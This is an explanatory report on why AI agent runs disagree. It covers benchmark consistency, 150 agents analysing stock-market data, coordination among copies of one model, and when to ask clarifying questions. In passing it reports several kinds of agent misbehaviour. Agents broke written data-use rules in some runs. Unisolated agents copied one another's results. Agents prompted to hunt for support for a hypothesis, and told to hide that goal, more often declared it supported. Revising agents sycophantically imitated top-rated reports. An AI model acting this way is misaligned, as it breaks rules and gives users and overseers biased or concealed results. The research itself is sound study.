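Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. Consistency improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

More recent results are more consistent on tasks that the models can do well. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found that an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, but about 36% in all ten. The number of runs and the selection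 of tasks differ, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

On harder tasks, the newest models' results still vary a great deal between runs. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar codebases, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 36 tasks, but in all five on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and every time on nine. In *Unsatz* (2026), which tests scientific discovery, GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome in all three attempts on 12 of 20 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did on 13.

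Overall scores can hide differences between runs of the same task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest total score but varied the most on individual tasks, because good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others.

### What a test has to hold fixed

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to separate unclear instructions from other causes of variation. They ran each OSWorld task three times with its original instruction and three times with a version that spelled out what the grading program would check.

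| Model | Average success, original and clarified | Success in all three runs, original and clarified | Gap between the two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6%, 68.1% | 45.4%, 57.6% | 12.2, 10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2%, 73.1% | 61.2%, 67.3% | 9.0, 5.8 points |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8%, 55.5% | 35.7%, 38.2% | 15.1, 17.3 points |

If every task either always succeeded or always failed, the average success rate would equal the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs, so the gap between these two figures reflects inconsistency. Clearer instructions helped all three models succeed, but the gap narrowed for only two of them and remained substantial for all three. Most of the inconsistency therefore had another source, such as agents choosing different plans for a task they had understood.

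Small changes to the test setup also affect results. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered the share of tasks Claude completed in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. In Mehta's tests, Gemini 3 Pro at first took identical paths in more than 99% of runs because the hosting service was not fully applying the temperature setting. After Mehta adjusted a second sampling setting, the average rose to 3.2 different paths per question.

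To measure how much an underspecified instruction makes an agent's interpretations diverge, a test should change only the instruction and keep the model version, sampling settings, scaffold, tools and starting environment the same. It should run both the full and the cut-down instruction repeatedly, then group the runs by the target, scope or purpose the agent chose. Suppose two runs pick the same branch 98% of the time when the instruction names it and 58% of the time when it says "the old branch". The missing name then accounts for about 40 points of disagreement. Grouping runs by the sequence of actions instead would inflate the estimate. Huang and colleagues found that missing context makes runs longer, and Mehta found that longer runs take more varied paths.

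The test also needs enough runs to catch rare behaviour. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one clearly specified task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke written rules about which data it could use. At that rate, a test with five runs would miss the behaviour 85% of the time.

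## One research question given to 150 coding agents

Agents doing research also reach different answers when their instructions are vague. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 coding agents the same stock-market data and the same six questions, and had each agent work alone. The agents had identical tools and instructions, so their answers could differ only because of the underlying model or random sampling. Some questions defined the quantity to measure, while others left the definition to the agent.

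### Six questions about one fund

The dataset has more than 7 billion rows and covers trading from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In March 2026, Gao and Xiao ran 100 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6, all in the Claude Code scaffold. Anthropic has since released newer models.

The questions asked whether six features of the market had changed over the decade:

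- market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk, so that past prices don't help predict future ones
- the quoted spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices on offer
- the realized spread, which is the part of that gap that the trader supplying the quote keeps as profit
- trading volume
- volatility within the day
- price impact, or how far trades move the price.

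For each question, the agent had to propose a measure, estimate its average change per year, test whether that change differed from zero, and explain the result in a report. The median agent took 53 minutes. Because agents reported their results in different units, a separate agent converted every estimate to a yearly percentage change relative to the measure's average level.

Each agent worked in its own sealed container. In trial runs without this isolation, agents had found and copied one another's results, so any agreement between them would have meant little.

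### Two readings of "trading volume"

The volume question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Volume can mean the number of shares traded or their value in dollars. Ninety agents measured dollar value and found that volume grew about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell about 4.6% a year.

Both answers can be correct because the price of a share rose over the decade. If the price rises by 10% in a year while the number of shares traded falls by 5%, the dollar value of trading rises by 4.5%.

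All 150 estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. Someone who read only one report would have seen a significant result and no sign that another agent had found the opposite. The standard error in such a report describes only the uncertainty that remains after the agent has chosen a measure.

Gao and Xiao describe the spread of answers with the interquartile range, which is the distance between the lowest and highest estimates in the middle half. For trading volume, the middle half runs from −4.60% to +6.09%, a range of 10.69 percentage points. The range is only 0.25 points among the agents that measured volume in dollars, and 0.11 points among those that measured it in shares. Nearly all the spread came from the two readings of "volume", and very little from ordinary variation between runs.

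| Quantity | Median yearly change | Interquartile range (points) | Range with the main choice fixed | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 | Autocorrelation or variance ratio |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | Original or logarithmic scale |
| Realized spread | 4.75% | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 | How to weight trades |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | Dollars or shares |
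| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 | Original or logarithmic scale |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59 | Which measure of impact |

The last row leaves out six agents that used a rare third measure when it gives the range with the choice fixed.

A definition can help agents agree, but a gap in the instructions matters when agents fill it in different ways that lead to different numbers. The instructions defined the quoted spread as the difference between the best ask and the best bid price, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen, by similar amounts. The instructions also defined the realized spread, but they didn't specify whether a large trade should count for more than a small one, and the estimates varied widely. The volatility question had no formula, yet the agents still gave similar answers.

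Market efficiency is the exception in the table, because fixing the main choice hardly narrows the range. Some agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price movement predicts the next. Others used the variance ratio, which checks whether prices spread out over longer periods as fast as a random walk would. Among the agents that chose autocorrelation, some kept its sign and others took its absolute value. The median estimate was −0.6% a year with the sign and +1.6% without it. A reader of the report could easily miss this choice, whereas anyone can understand the difference between dollars and shares.

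### Differences within a model and between models

Opus and Sonnet agents tended to choose different measures. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose variance ratios. For trading volume, the Sonnet agents split evenly between measuring it in dollars and in shares, and 80% of the Opus agents chose dollars.

The choice of model accounts for about 69% of the variance in how agents measured market efficiency, but only about 8% for trading volume. If a share p of agents picks one of two options, the variance of that choice is p(1 − p). For trading volume, 60% of all agents chose dollars, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance within each model was 0.25 for Sonnet and 0.16 for Opus, which average 0.22 when weighted by the number of agents. The remaining 0.02, about 8% of the total, comes from the difference between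 the models. The same calculation gives the 69% for market efficiency.

Gao and Xiao conclude that much of the variation in estimates comes from differences between models. Their earlier report of the same experiment, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), only partly supports this. Differences between models explained 45% of the variance in estimates of the quoted spread and 13% for market efficiency, but less than 10% for the realized spread, trading volume and price impact.

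To check whether the results were specific to Anthropic's models, Gao and Xiao gave the same instructions to 36 Codex agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Of the 35 that finished, 34 measured volume in shares. The interquartile range for volume was 1.69 points, compared with 10.69 for the Claude agents. The one Codex agent that measured volume in dollars found growth of 5.8% a year, close to the result from the Claude agents that also used dollars.

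The two companies' models gave almost the same answers when it was clear what to measure. The median change in the quoted spread was −6.2% for both, and the median change in volatility was 2.9% for Codex and 3.1% for Claude. The volume question was equally vague for both, but someone who had run only the Codex agents would have seen nearly all of them find a decline.

The interquartile range can also leave out a minority. Of the 50 Opus agents, 40 measured dollars and 10 measured shares. The middle half of their estimates therefore falls entirely within the dollar group, so the range would be close to zero even though one in five agents found the opposite trend. The 68% chance that two of these agents picked the same reading is a better measure of their disagreement.

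### How human research teams compare

Human researchers disagree in the same way. In a study published in 2018, 29 teams used one set of football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study in finance, in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses on the same data. It calls the uncertainty added by researchers' choices "nonstandard errors", to distinguish it from the standard errors that come from sampling.

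Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on that study, but they used different data, and only the question about market efficiency appears in both. On that question, 63% of the human teams chose variance ratios and 37% chose autocorrelation, compared with 42% and 58% of the Claude agents.

The agents used a much narrower range of statistical methods. To estimate a yearly trend, 58% of the human teams averaged the percentage changes from each period to the next. All 150 agents instead fitted a straight line to the data over time, sometimes after taking logarithms.

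The agents' unanimity shows that 150 runs can all leave out an approach that most human experts would choose. It isn't clear that the agents missed anything useful, because averaging percentage changes can mislead when a series is noisy. A quantity that falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100 has changed by −50% and +100%, an average of +25%, although it ended where it began. Averaging percentage changes also produced some of the most extreme results in the human study.

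Gao and Xiao caution that their instruction sheet may have contributed. It asked for an average per-year change in percentage points and a test against no change, which suggests fitting a trend line. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) ran GPT-5.2 158 times on the data from the human study, with the same project materials the human teams had received. All 158 runs fitted a trend, compared with 36% of the human teams. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since most of the people who read it chose something else, but models may still follow a hint in the wording more uniformly than people do.

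GPT-5.2 also never removed or capped outliers (extreme values that can distort an average), which about a third of the human teams did when testing market efficiency. Unlike the human teams, the model could not check the data for anything odd. The data were confidential, so it wrote its code from a description of them.

Fewer methods did not always mean more agreement. Huang, Menkveld and Yu report that AI results generally varied less than human ones, but the interquartile range for GPT-5.2 was narrower than that for the human teams on only three of the six hypotheses. It was equal on one and wider on two. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was narrower on five, so the clearest difference is that the model produced fewer extreme results.

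One of their hypotheses concerned the share of trading that brokers' clients account for. The runs split almost evenly between measuring trading in euros (51%) and in contracts (49%). Unlike with trading volume, the choice hardly affected the results, and the interquartile range was only 0.1 points. The price of a contract affects both the clients' trading and total trading, so it mostly cancels out of the share. Comparing only the results would therefore miss that the two groups measured trading differently.

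### Why written reviews left the spread unchanged

The agents first worked alone. Gao and Xiao then gave each agent two written reviews of its report, one by a Sonnet agent and one by an Opus agent, and asked it to revise. In the third stage, each agent read the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest and revised again. The table gives the interquartile range in percentage points after each stage.

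| Quantity | Working alone | After written reviews | After reading top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The reviews had almost no effect on the spread. After reading them, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but the changes had no common direction. On trading volume, 41% of the agents moved towards the middle of the group and 40% moved away from it. Across all six questions, slightly more moved away from the middle (36%) than towards it (28%).

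This makes sense because the reviewers were asked to point out the main weaknesses in each report's statistical strategy, not to settle what "trading volume" meant. Each agent received different criticisms and made different changes. The reviewers also knew no more than the agents about why someone wanted the answer, so they could point out that the other measure existed but had no good grounds for choosing between the two.

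In the human study, the spread fell by 47% over four stages of feedback. That figure isn't directly comparable, because most of the hypotheses differed and the human study had an extra final stage in which teams could update their estimates.

### Agreement through imitation

Reading the top-rated reports had a much larger effect. For price impact, four of the five reports used the same measure, how far the price moves after individual trades. After reading them, 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to this measure, and the interquartile range fell by 80%.

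Of the five top-rated reports, two measured trading volume in dollars, two in shares and one by the number of trades. Gao and Xiao found that 78 of the 90 agents that had measured dollars then switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had measured shares switched to dollars. Another 17 switched to the number of trades, which no agent had used before. The spread across the whole group did not change.

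The typical answer did change, however, even though the data and the question stayed the same. Before this stage, most agents measured dollars, and the median estimate was growth of 5.8% a year. Afterwards, 88 of the 150 measured shares, so the median agent would have reported a decline.

Gao and Xiao describe this as a near-random reshuffle caused by imitation, and they suggest that it reflects sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what they are shown. Imitation explains the price-impact results well but doesn't fully explain the trading-volume results. If each agent had copied one of the five reports at random, about 40% would have kept their original measure, because two of the reports used dollars and two used shares, but only 9% did. The agents seem to have treated the request for another revision as a reason to change something. Gao and Xiao had no comparison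 group that revised a third time without seeing the top-rated reports, so they can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of being asked to revise again.

Among agents that interpreted the question the same way, results became almost identical. The range fell from 0.25 points to 0.007 among agents measuring dollars, and from 0.11 to 0.001 among those measuring shares. The widely quoted reductions of 80% to 99% describe groups like these, in which every agent already used the same measure. The overall spread often fell by less.

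On two questions, the examples increased disagreement. After seeing them, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation to measure market efficiency switched to variance ratios. Some agents kept the sign of the result, as two of the top-rated reports had, and found a rise of about 5.5% a year, while others dropped the sign and found almost no change. On volatility, the share of agents that adjusted for the unusual years 2020 and 2022 rose from 1% to 96% as they copied the examples, but the effect of the adjustment depended on whether they had taken logarithms.

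AI reviewers had also chosen the five reports, so their preferences may have influenced what the agents copied. For example, an Opus reviewer might prefer the variance ratios that Opus agents always used. Gao and Xiao acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### Nearly 5,000 analyses of a fixed quantity

The obvious remedy for disagreement caused by unclear quantities is to state the quantity. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) did this in a study of 4,946 runs on three datasets: the football data from the 2018 study, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and surveys of American voters. For the football data, the agent had to estimate the difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin, after adjusting for other factors. The instructions for the other two datasets were equally specific.

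The runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from China. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or unsuitable statistics. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

Conclusions still differed among the runs that passed. For the voter surveys, the question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Valid estimates ranged from negative to positive. The instructions specified which number to report, but agents still had to decide which other factors to adjust for, whether to combine surveys from different years and how to calculate the uncertainty. Each agent also had to declare the hypothesis supported or not supported, and a small difference in an estimate can reverse that verdict.

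Bertran and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the task. They gave some agents neutral instructions, told some that the hypothesis was probably false, and told others that it was probably true. In two further prompts, they told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis. The stronger version made this the agent's main objective and included an instruction not to mention it in the report.

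The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the strongest prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the voter surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. These prompts are the two extremes, and the strongest one gives the agent a different goal, so the gap mainly measures how far agents will go when asked to find support. Merely describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely made a modest difference.

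The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest prompt and 23% of runs with neutral instructions, which narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not eliminate it. It is unclear how well the auditor judges such work, and the auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models it was checking.

Another experiment found a smaller effect. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with a neutral prompt and a biased one, and tracked 193 choices they made along the way. With the biased prompt, Claude Code made 109 of these choices more or less often, and Codex 68. The final verdicts changed much less, with the number of runs that supported the hypothesis rising from two in 20 to five in 20 for Claude Code, and from three to four for Codex. With so few runs, chance could account for both increases and for many of the changes in individual choices.

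More detailed instructions can make agents' answers agree more closely. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's result. The test covered only one method and one question, but it suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from choices the instructions had left open.

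### Is the disagreement a fault?

Gao and Xiao argue that disagreement between runs often accurately reflects an unsettled question. A language model is trained on decades of research in which some papers measure volume in dollars and others in shares, so it learns that both are acceptable. On their view, training a model to choose dollars every time would only hide the uncertainty. They propose running a group of agents before a human study begins, to find out where its question needs to be more precise.

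That is a good use of agents when they disagree, but relying on their agreement is riskier. Among Sonnet agents, 87% chose autocorrelation, while no Opus agents did, and nearly all the Codex agents measured volume in shares. If the agents simply reflected the research literature, models trained on similar material should divide in similar proportions. A split between agents shows that more than one approach is available, but its size is weak evidence of how many experts would choose each one.

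Gao and Xiao also suggest that the spread among AI agents may set a lower bound on the spread among human researchers, because people also differ in training and incentives. They could not test this because no human teams had worked on their questions. Huang, Menkveld and Yu's results count against the suggestion as a general rule. On one of their simpler hypotheses, about the types of orders that clients place, the interquartile range was 4.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.8 for the human teams.

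Gao and Xiao have since used agents to list the possible choices instead of sampling them. One agent lists reasonable ways to analyse a published study, another rejects the invalid ones, and a program runs combinations of those that remain. They applied this to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 each. All 216 combinations for one paper gave an effect in the published direction, while 78% of the 108 combinations for another gave an effect in the opposite direction. The method still depends on the model that does the listing. When a model from a second company repeated the exercise, it agreed with the first model about the validity of 66% of the options both had proposed, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers.

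The person who asked the question needs the agent's reading to suit their purpose. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) calls a result "task-valid" if it satisfies the instructions and "user-valid" if it also fits the user's circumstances. In the paper's example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent finds the correct price for state residents, but some of the pupils live elsewhere. Dollar volume and share volume are both task-valid. A broker who earns a fee on each share needs the number of shares, while someone studying how much money passes through the market needs the dollar value.

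The disagreement over volume therefore reflects a real ambiguity in the question, but an agent that reports one answer without mentioning the other serves its user badly. It is harder to defend the many agents that switched measures after seeing the top-rated reports, because they had learned nothing that made the new measure more suitable than the old one.

Users can't be expected to spot the missing alternative themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed AI-generated data analyses to 48 people. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely proposed a different method. Those who saw only one analysis, chosen for its extreme result, tended to shift their beliefs too far towards that result. Those who saw several analyses relied less on the extreme result and ended up with beliefs closer to the middle of the range, but found the task more demanding. Three analyses seemed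 to be enough, since showing nine added little benefit.

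## Copies of one model dividing a single job

The agents in Gao and Xiao's stock-market experiment worked alone, so two readings of "trading volume" produced two kinds of report. When several agents share a job, their readings have to be compatible because their work is combined into one result. Companies often build such teams from copies of one model, which run on the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training) but have separate contexts. Human managers and commanders often misread one another's intentions, and using copies seems to offer a way to avoid this.

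### The argument from identical copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, with "everything flowing from a single coherent vision". Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

This forecast is about far more capable AI, and it doesn't rest on copying alone. Patel also expects AIs to exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other, and to merge what they have learned. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right. Experiments on today's agents can't settle that forecast, but they can test a simpler argument about copies:

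1. Copies share weights, so they share dispositions.
2. Copies that share dispositions settle on the same reading of an instruction.
3. Copies that settle on the same reading take actions that fit together.

Copies of a model share dispositions in the sense that, given exactly the same context, they assign almost the same probabilities to the next token. They can still choose differently, as Gao and Xiao's Sonnet agents did when they split evenly over trading volume. Copies on a team also have different contexts, since each works on its own part of the job and sees different results.

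When Anthropic built a team of agents to do research, it found that copies of a model can interfere with each other's work even when they interpret the goal the same way.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and gives them to subagents working in parallel. In the version Anthropic tested, the lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, so the subagents were copies of one another but not of the lead.

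In early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system, the lead agent could give subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". According to ByteByteGo's summary, *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage while two others ran nearly identical searches on 2025 supply chains.

The short instruction didn't specify which shortage to research or which subagent should do what. One copy researched 2021, while the other two chose the same different period and duplicated each other's work. This disagreement counts against the idea that copies of a model always interpret an instruction the same way. If the first copy had chosen the same period as the other two, Anthropic would have had three sets of near-identical searches and nothing on 2021.

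Anthropic responded by teaching the lead to delegate in more detail. According to ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude*, each subagent now needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The objective narrows what the instruction means, and the boundaries divide the work. A lead might ask one subagent for the causes of the 2021 shortage and another for chip supply in 2025, and tell each not to cover the other period.

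Anthropic also added rules about team size. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026) reports a range from one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding to ten or more subagents with divided responsibilities for complex research.

The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic attributes the success of such teams mainly to their using more tokens on a problem, so the figure is weak evidence of how well copies coordinate. One of its examples is finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead can divide that job by giving each subagent some of the companies, but it has no such list to divide when the topic is vague, such as a shortage.

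### Focal points and the tacit coordination study

The semiconductor example is a single anecdote. Researchers have studied the underlying problem more systematically with games in which players can't communicate.

In the simplest games, the players have to make the same choice. Suppose two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. If they guessed at random, they would match one time in 100. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points.

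In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, and each question came with three instructions: "pick" any option, "guess" what a partner would choose, and "coordinate" by matching a partner's choice. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, all now old. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

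The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Picking options at random scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
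| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models matched about as well as people or better, but most of their agreement seems to come from shared habits rather than from trying to match. People's scores rose sharply when they were trying to match someone, from 1.20 to 2.18 in Nottingham. The models' scores rose much less, because they already agreed without a partner.

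The table compares models within a family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham "guess" and "coordinate" tasks. This fits the stable differences between model families in the stock-market experiment and supports the view that similar models match more easily.

But a shared habit can also produce different choices. One Nottingham question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Two copies with that habit will disagree if their lists start with different options, much as two agents might if a search tool ranked its results differently for each. More reasoning didn't help, as GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and still chose the first option.

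Including a shared clue in the prompt worked better. On a question about times of the week, people favoured Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt said both players came from Nottingham, nearly all the models' answers were Saturday night, and the score reached 4.74 out of 5.

### Telling copies that they are copies

Copies might do better if they were told about each other. Each could then work out its own choice and predict that the other would make the same one, an idea known as superrationality.

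In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a two-player game. The first player sees a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which animal it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal. Players with no agreed signal do best to remove the wall. If two copies both default to using "on" for cat, they can use the light and keep all 10 points.

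Gemini 3 Pro consistently treated "on" as meaning cat, so it worked well with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 had no consistent meaning for "on", and at first it removed the wall about 75% of the time. Being told that its partner was an identical instance made it rely on a convention that it didn't have. It then removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner couldn't use the light to identify the animal.

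### Why splitting is harder than matching

Dividing a job requires agents to make different choices rather than matching ones. *Theory of Scene* sets out the mathematics. Suppose two copies have the same context and choose independently among K options, where each option has its own probability p, the same for both copies. They match with probability Σ p², the measure of agreement used earlier for repeated runs, and differ with probability 1 − Σ p². They are certain to match if both always choose the same option, but their probability of differing is at most 1 − 1/K, which they reach by choosing uniformly at random.

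With eight options, two copies will choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. If they must take all eight over four rounds without ever choosing the same one, their chance of success is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. Three subagents that each choose one of three parts of a research topic will cover all three at most 22% of the time. These limits apply to any model, however capable, if nothing in the copies' contexts distinguishes them.

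*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) tested both problems with two agents running on a small Qwen model. The agents had ten steps to take eight targets. In the matching version, both had to choose the same target at the same time, and they succeeded in 96.7% of episodes. In the splitting version, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and success fell to 40.7%.

Asking each agent to first predict its partner's choice raised the success rate to 72.7% when the agents had to split, but lowered it to 86.7% when they had to match. Their predictions were right more than 90% of the time in matching tasks but only about 30% of the time in splitting tasks.

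The agents were also named Leader and Follower, but these names help only if both agents infer the same division of work from them. Yuan and colleagues then prompted each agent to work out whether a target needed one agent or both, and to use its role to find its share. The success rate rose to at least 99% in both versions. The prompt also told the agents to go through the targets in a standard order, which gave them part of the shared plan they had lacked.

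Some newer models can split choices without such help. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing single-round games against copies of themselves. On their scale, 1 is the best possible joint result, 0 is a standard game-theory benchmark and −1 is the worst. In games that reward players for choosing differently, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. It is unclear how Luna did this, because the researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which could break the tie, but also write that the copies had no such index. They didn't test the strongest models in larger teams, where most open-weight models did badly.

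Splitting a job is much easier when the situation suggests a natural division. In the Bargaining Table, another game in the study by Aharon and colleagues, two players on a grid each decide who should get each disc. If they disagree about a disc, both receive a penalty. Giving each disc to the nearer player is an obvious solution. GPT-oss-120B played much like a strategy that follows this rule when paired with the recorded choices of 93 students, and both sides scored well.

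### Two coding agents in one project

Software projects combine the two problems, because programmers have to work on different parts but agree on how those parts connect. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested pairs of agents running on the same model. Each agent received one request, and the final code had to satisfy both requests.

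The requests came from separate imagined developers, so they weren't quite parts of one job. But subagents are in a similar position when a lead agent splits a job without telling them how the parts connect.

In some pairs, both requests involve changing the same code. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants it in descending order. Either change works alone, but they can conflict because both agents may rewrite the same line. In other pairs, the agents' code has to share an interface. One agent might write a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary (a set of labelled entries).

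The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 competing pairs and 35 pairs that needed a shared interface. They tried three ways of merging the agents' work and counted a success if any merged result passed the tests.

| Arrangement | Competing requests | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, neither aware of the other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
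| Two agents exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 77% |

Three open-weight models showed the same pattern. An earlier test, *CooperBench* (2026), also found that agents did much worse in pairs. When paired, agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, around 50% less often than one agent building both features.

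When parallel agents received competing requests, 58% of their failures involved two pieces of code that each passed their own tests but failed together. Each agent had understood its own request, but the two had made incompatible changes to the same code, usually without knowing what the other had been asked to do.

Different interpretations of the request explain more of the failures with shared interfaces. In 53% of these failures, the two pieces merged cleanly but used different names, inputs or data formats, because the requests had left those details open and each copy chose its own.

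Messages could have prevented both kinds of failure, but the agents used them badly. They usually discussed the right part of the code, and in 59% of conversations about competing requests they reached a concrete agreement. However, they left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit, so the sender's plan often came too late to shape the work. Some pairs agreed on a sound design and still failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

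Giving each agent the other's request and telling them to solve both together raised success on competing requests from 20% to 56%. In 85% of those conversations, the agents decided who would own the disputed code. Runs where they did so passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others, although the agents may also have found it easier to agree on an owner when the task was easier.

Agents working one after the other did nearly as well and cost about the same as agents working in parallel, because the second agent could read the first one's code instead of guessing at it. Some conflicts remained. Agents that could also see the edit history overwrote their partner's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for agents that couldn't, apparently because they mistook it for a failed attempt at their own request.

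In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each write half the functions in a block of code, without seeing how the block stored its data. Their combined code passed 58% of tests when they had a full description of every function, and 25% when they had only the functions' names and inputs. With the same reduction in detail, a single agent that could see how the data was stored fell from 89% to 56%. Removing detail therefore lowered both scores by about the same amount, and the pair stayed roughly 30 points behind throughout.

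Part of that gap was deliberate, because Chacón Sartori had told one copy to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, to imitate two programmers with different habits. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how far copies with identical instructions would diverge, but the result shows that one differing line in their instructions can make copies write incompatible code.

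## What clarifying questions add when a software task is cut down

Two agents sharing a codebase did much better once each knew the other's task. An agent working for a person can often get missing information by asking a clarifying question, one whose answer would rule out some readings of the instruction. But questions take up the user's time, so they aren't always worth asking.

### When a question is worth asking

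An agent should ask when the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the loss caused by the question itself plus the loss it still expects after the answer.

Suppose a question takes five minutes and settles which reading is right, while acting on the wrong reading wastes 60 minutes. If the agent's best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so asking saves a net 13 minutes. If the chance of error is only 5%, guessing wastes three minutes on average, so the agent should guess. The break-even chance of error is 5/60, or about 8%.

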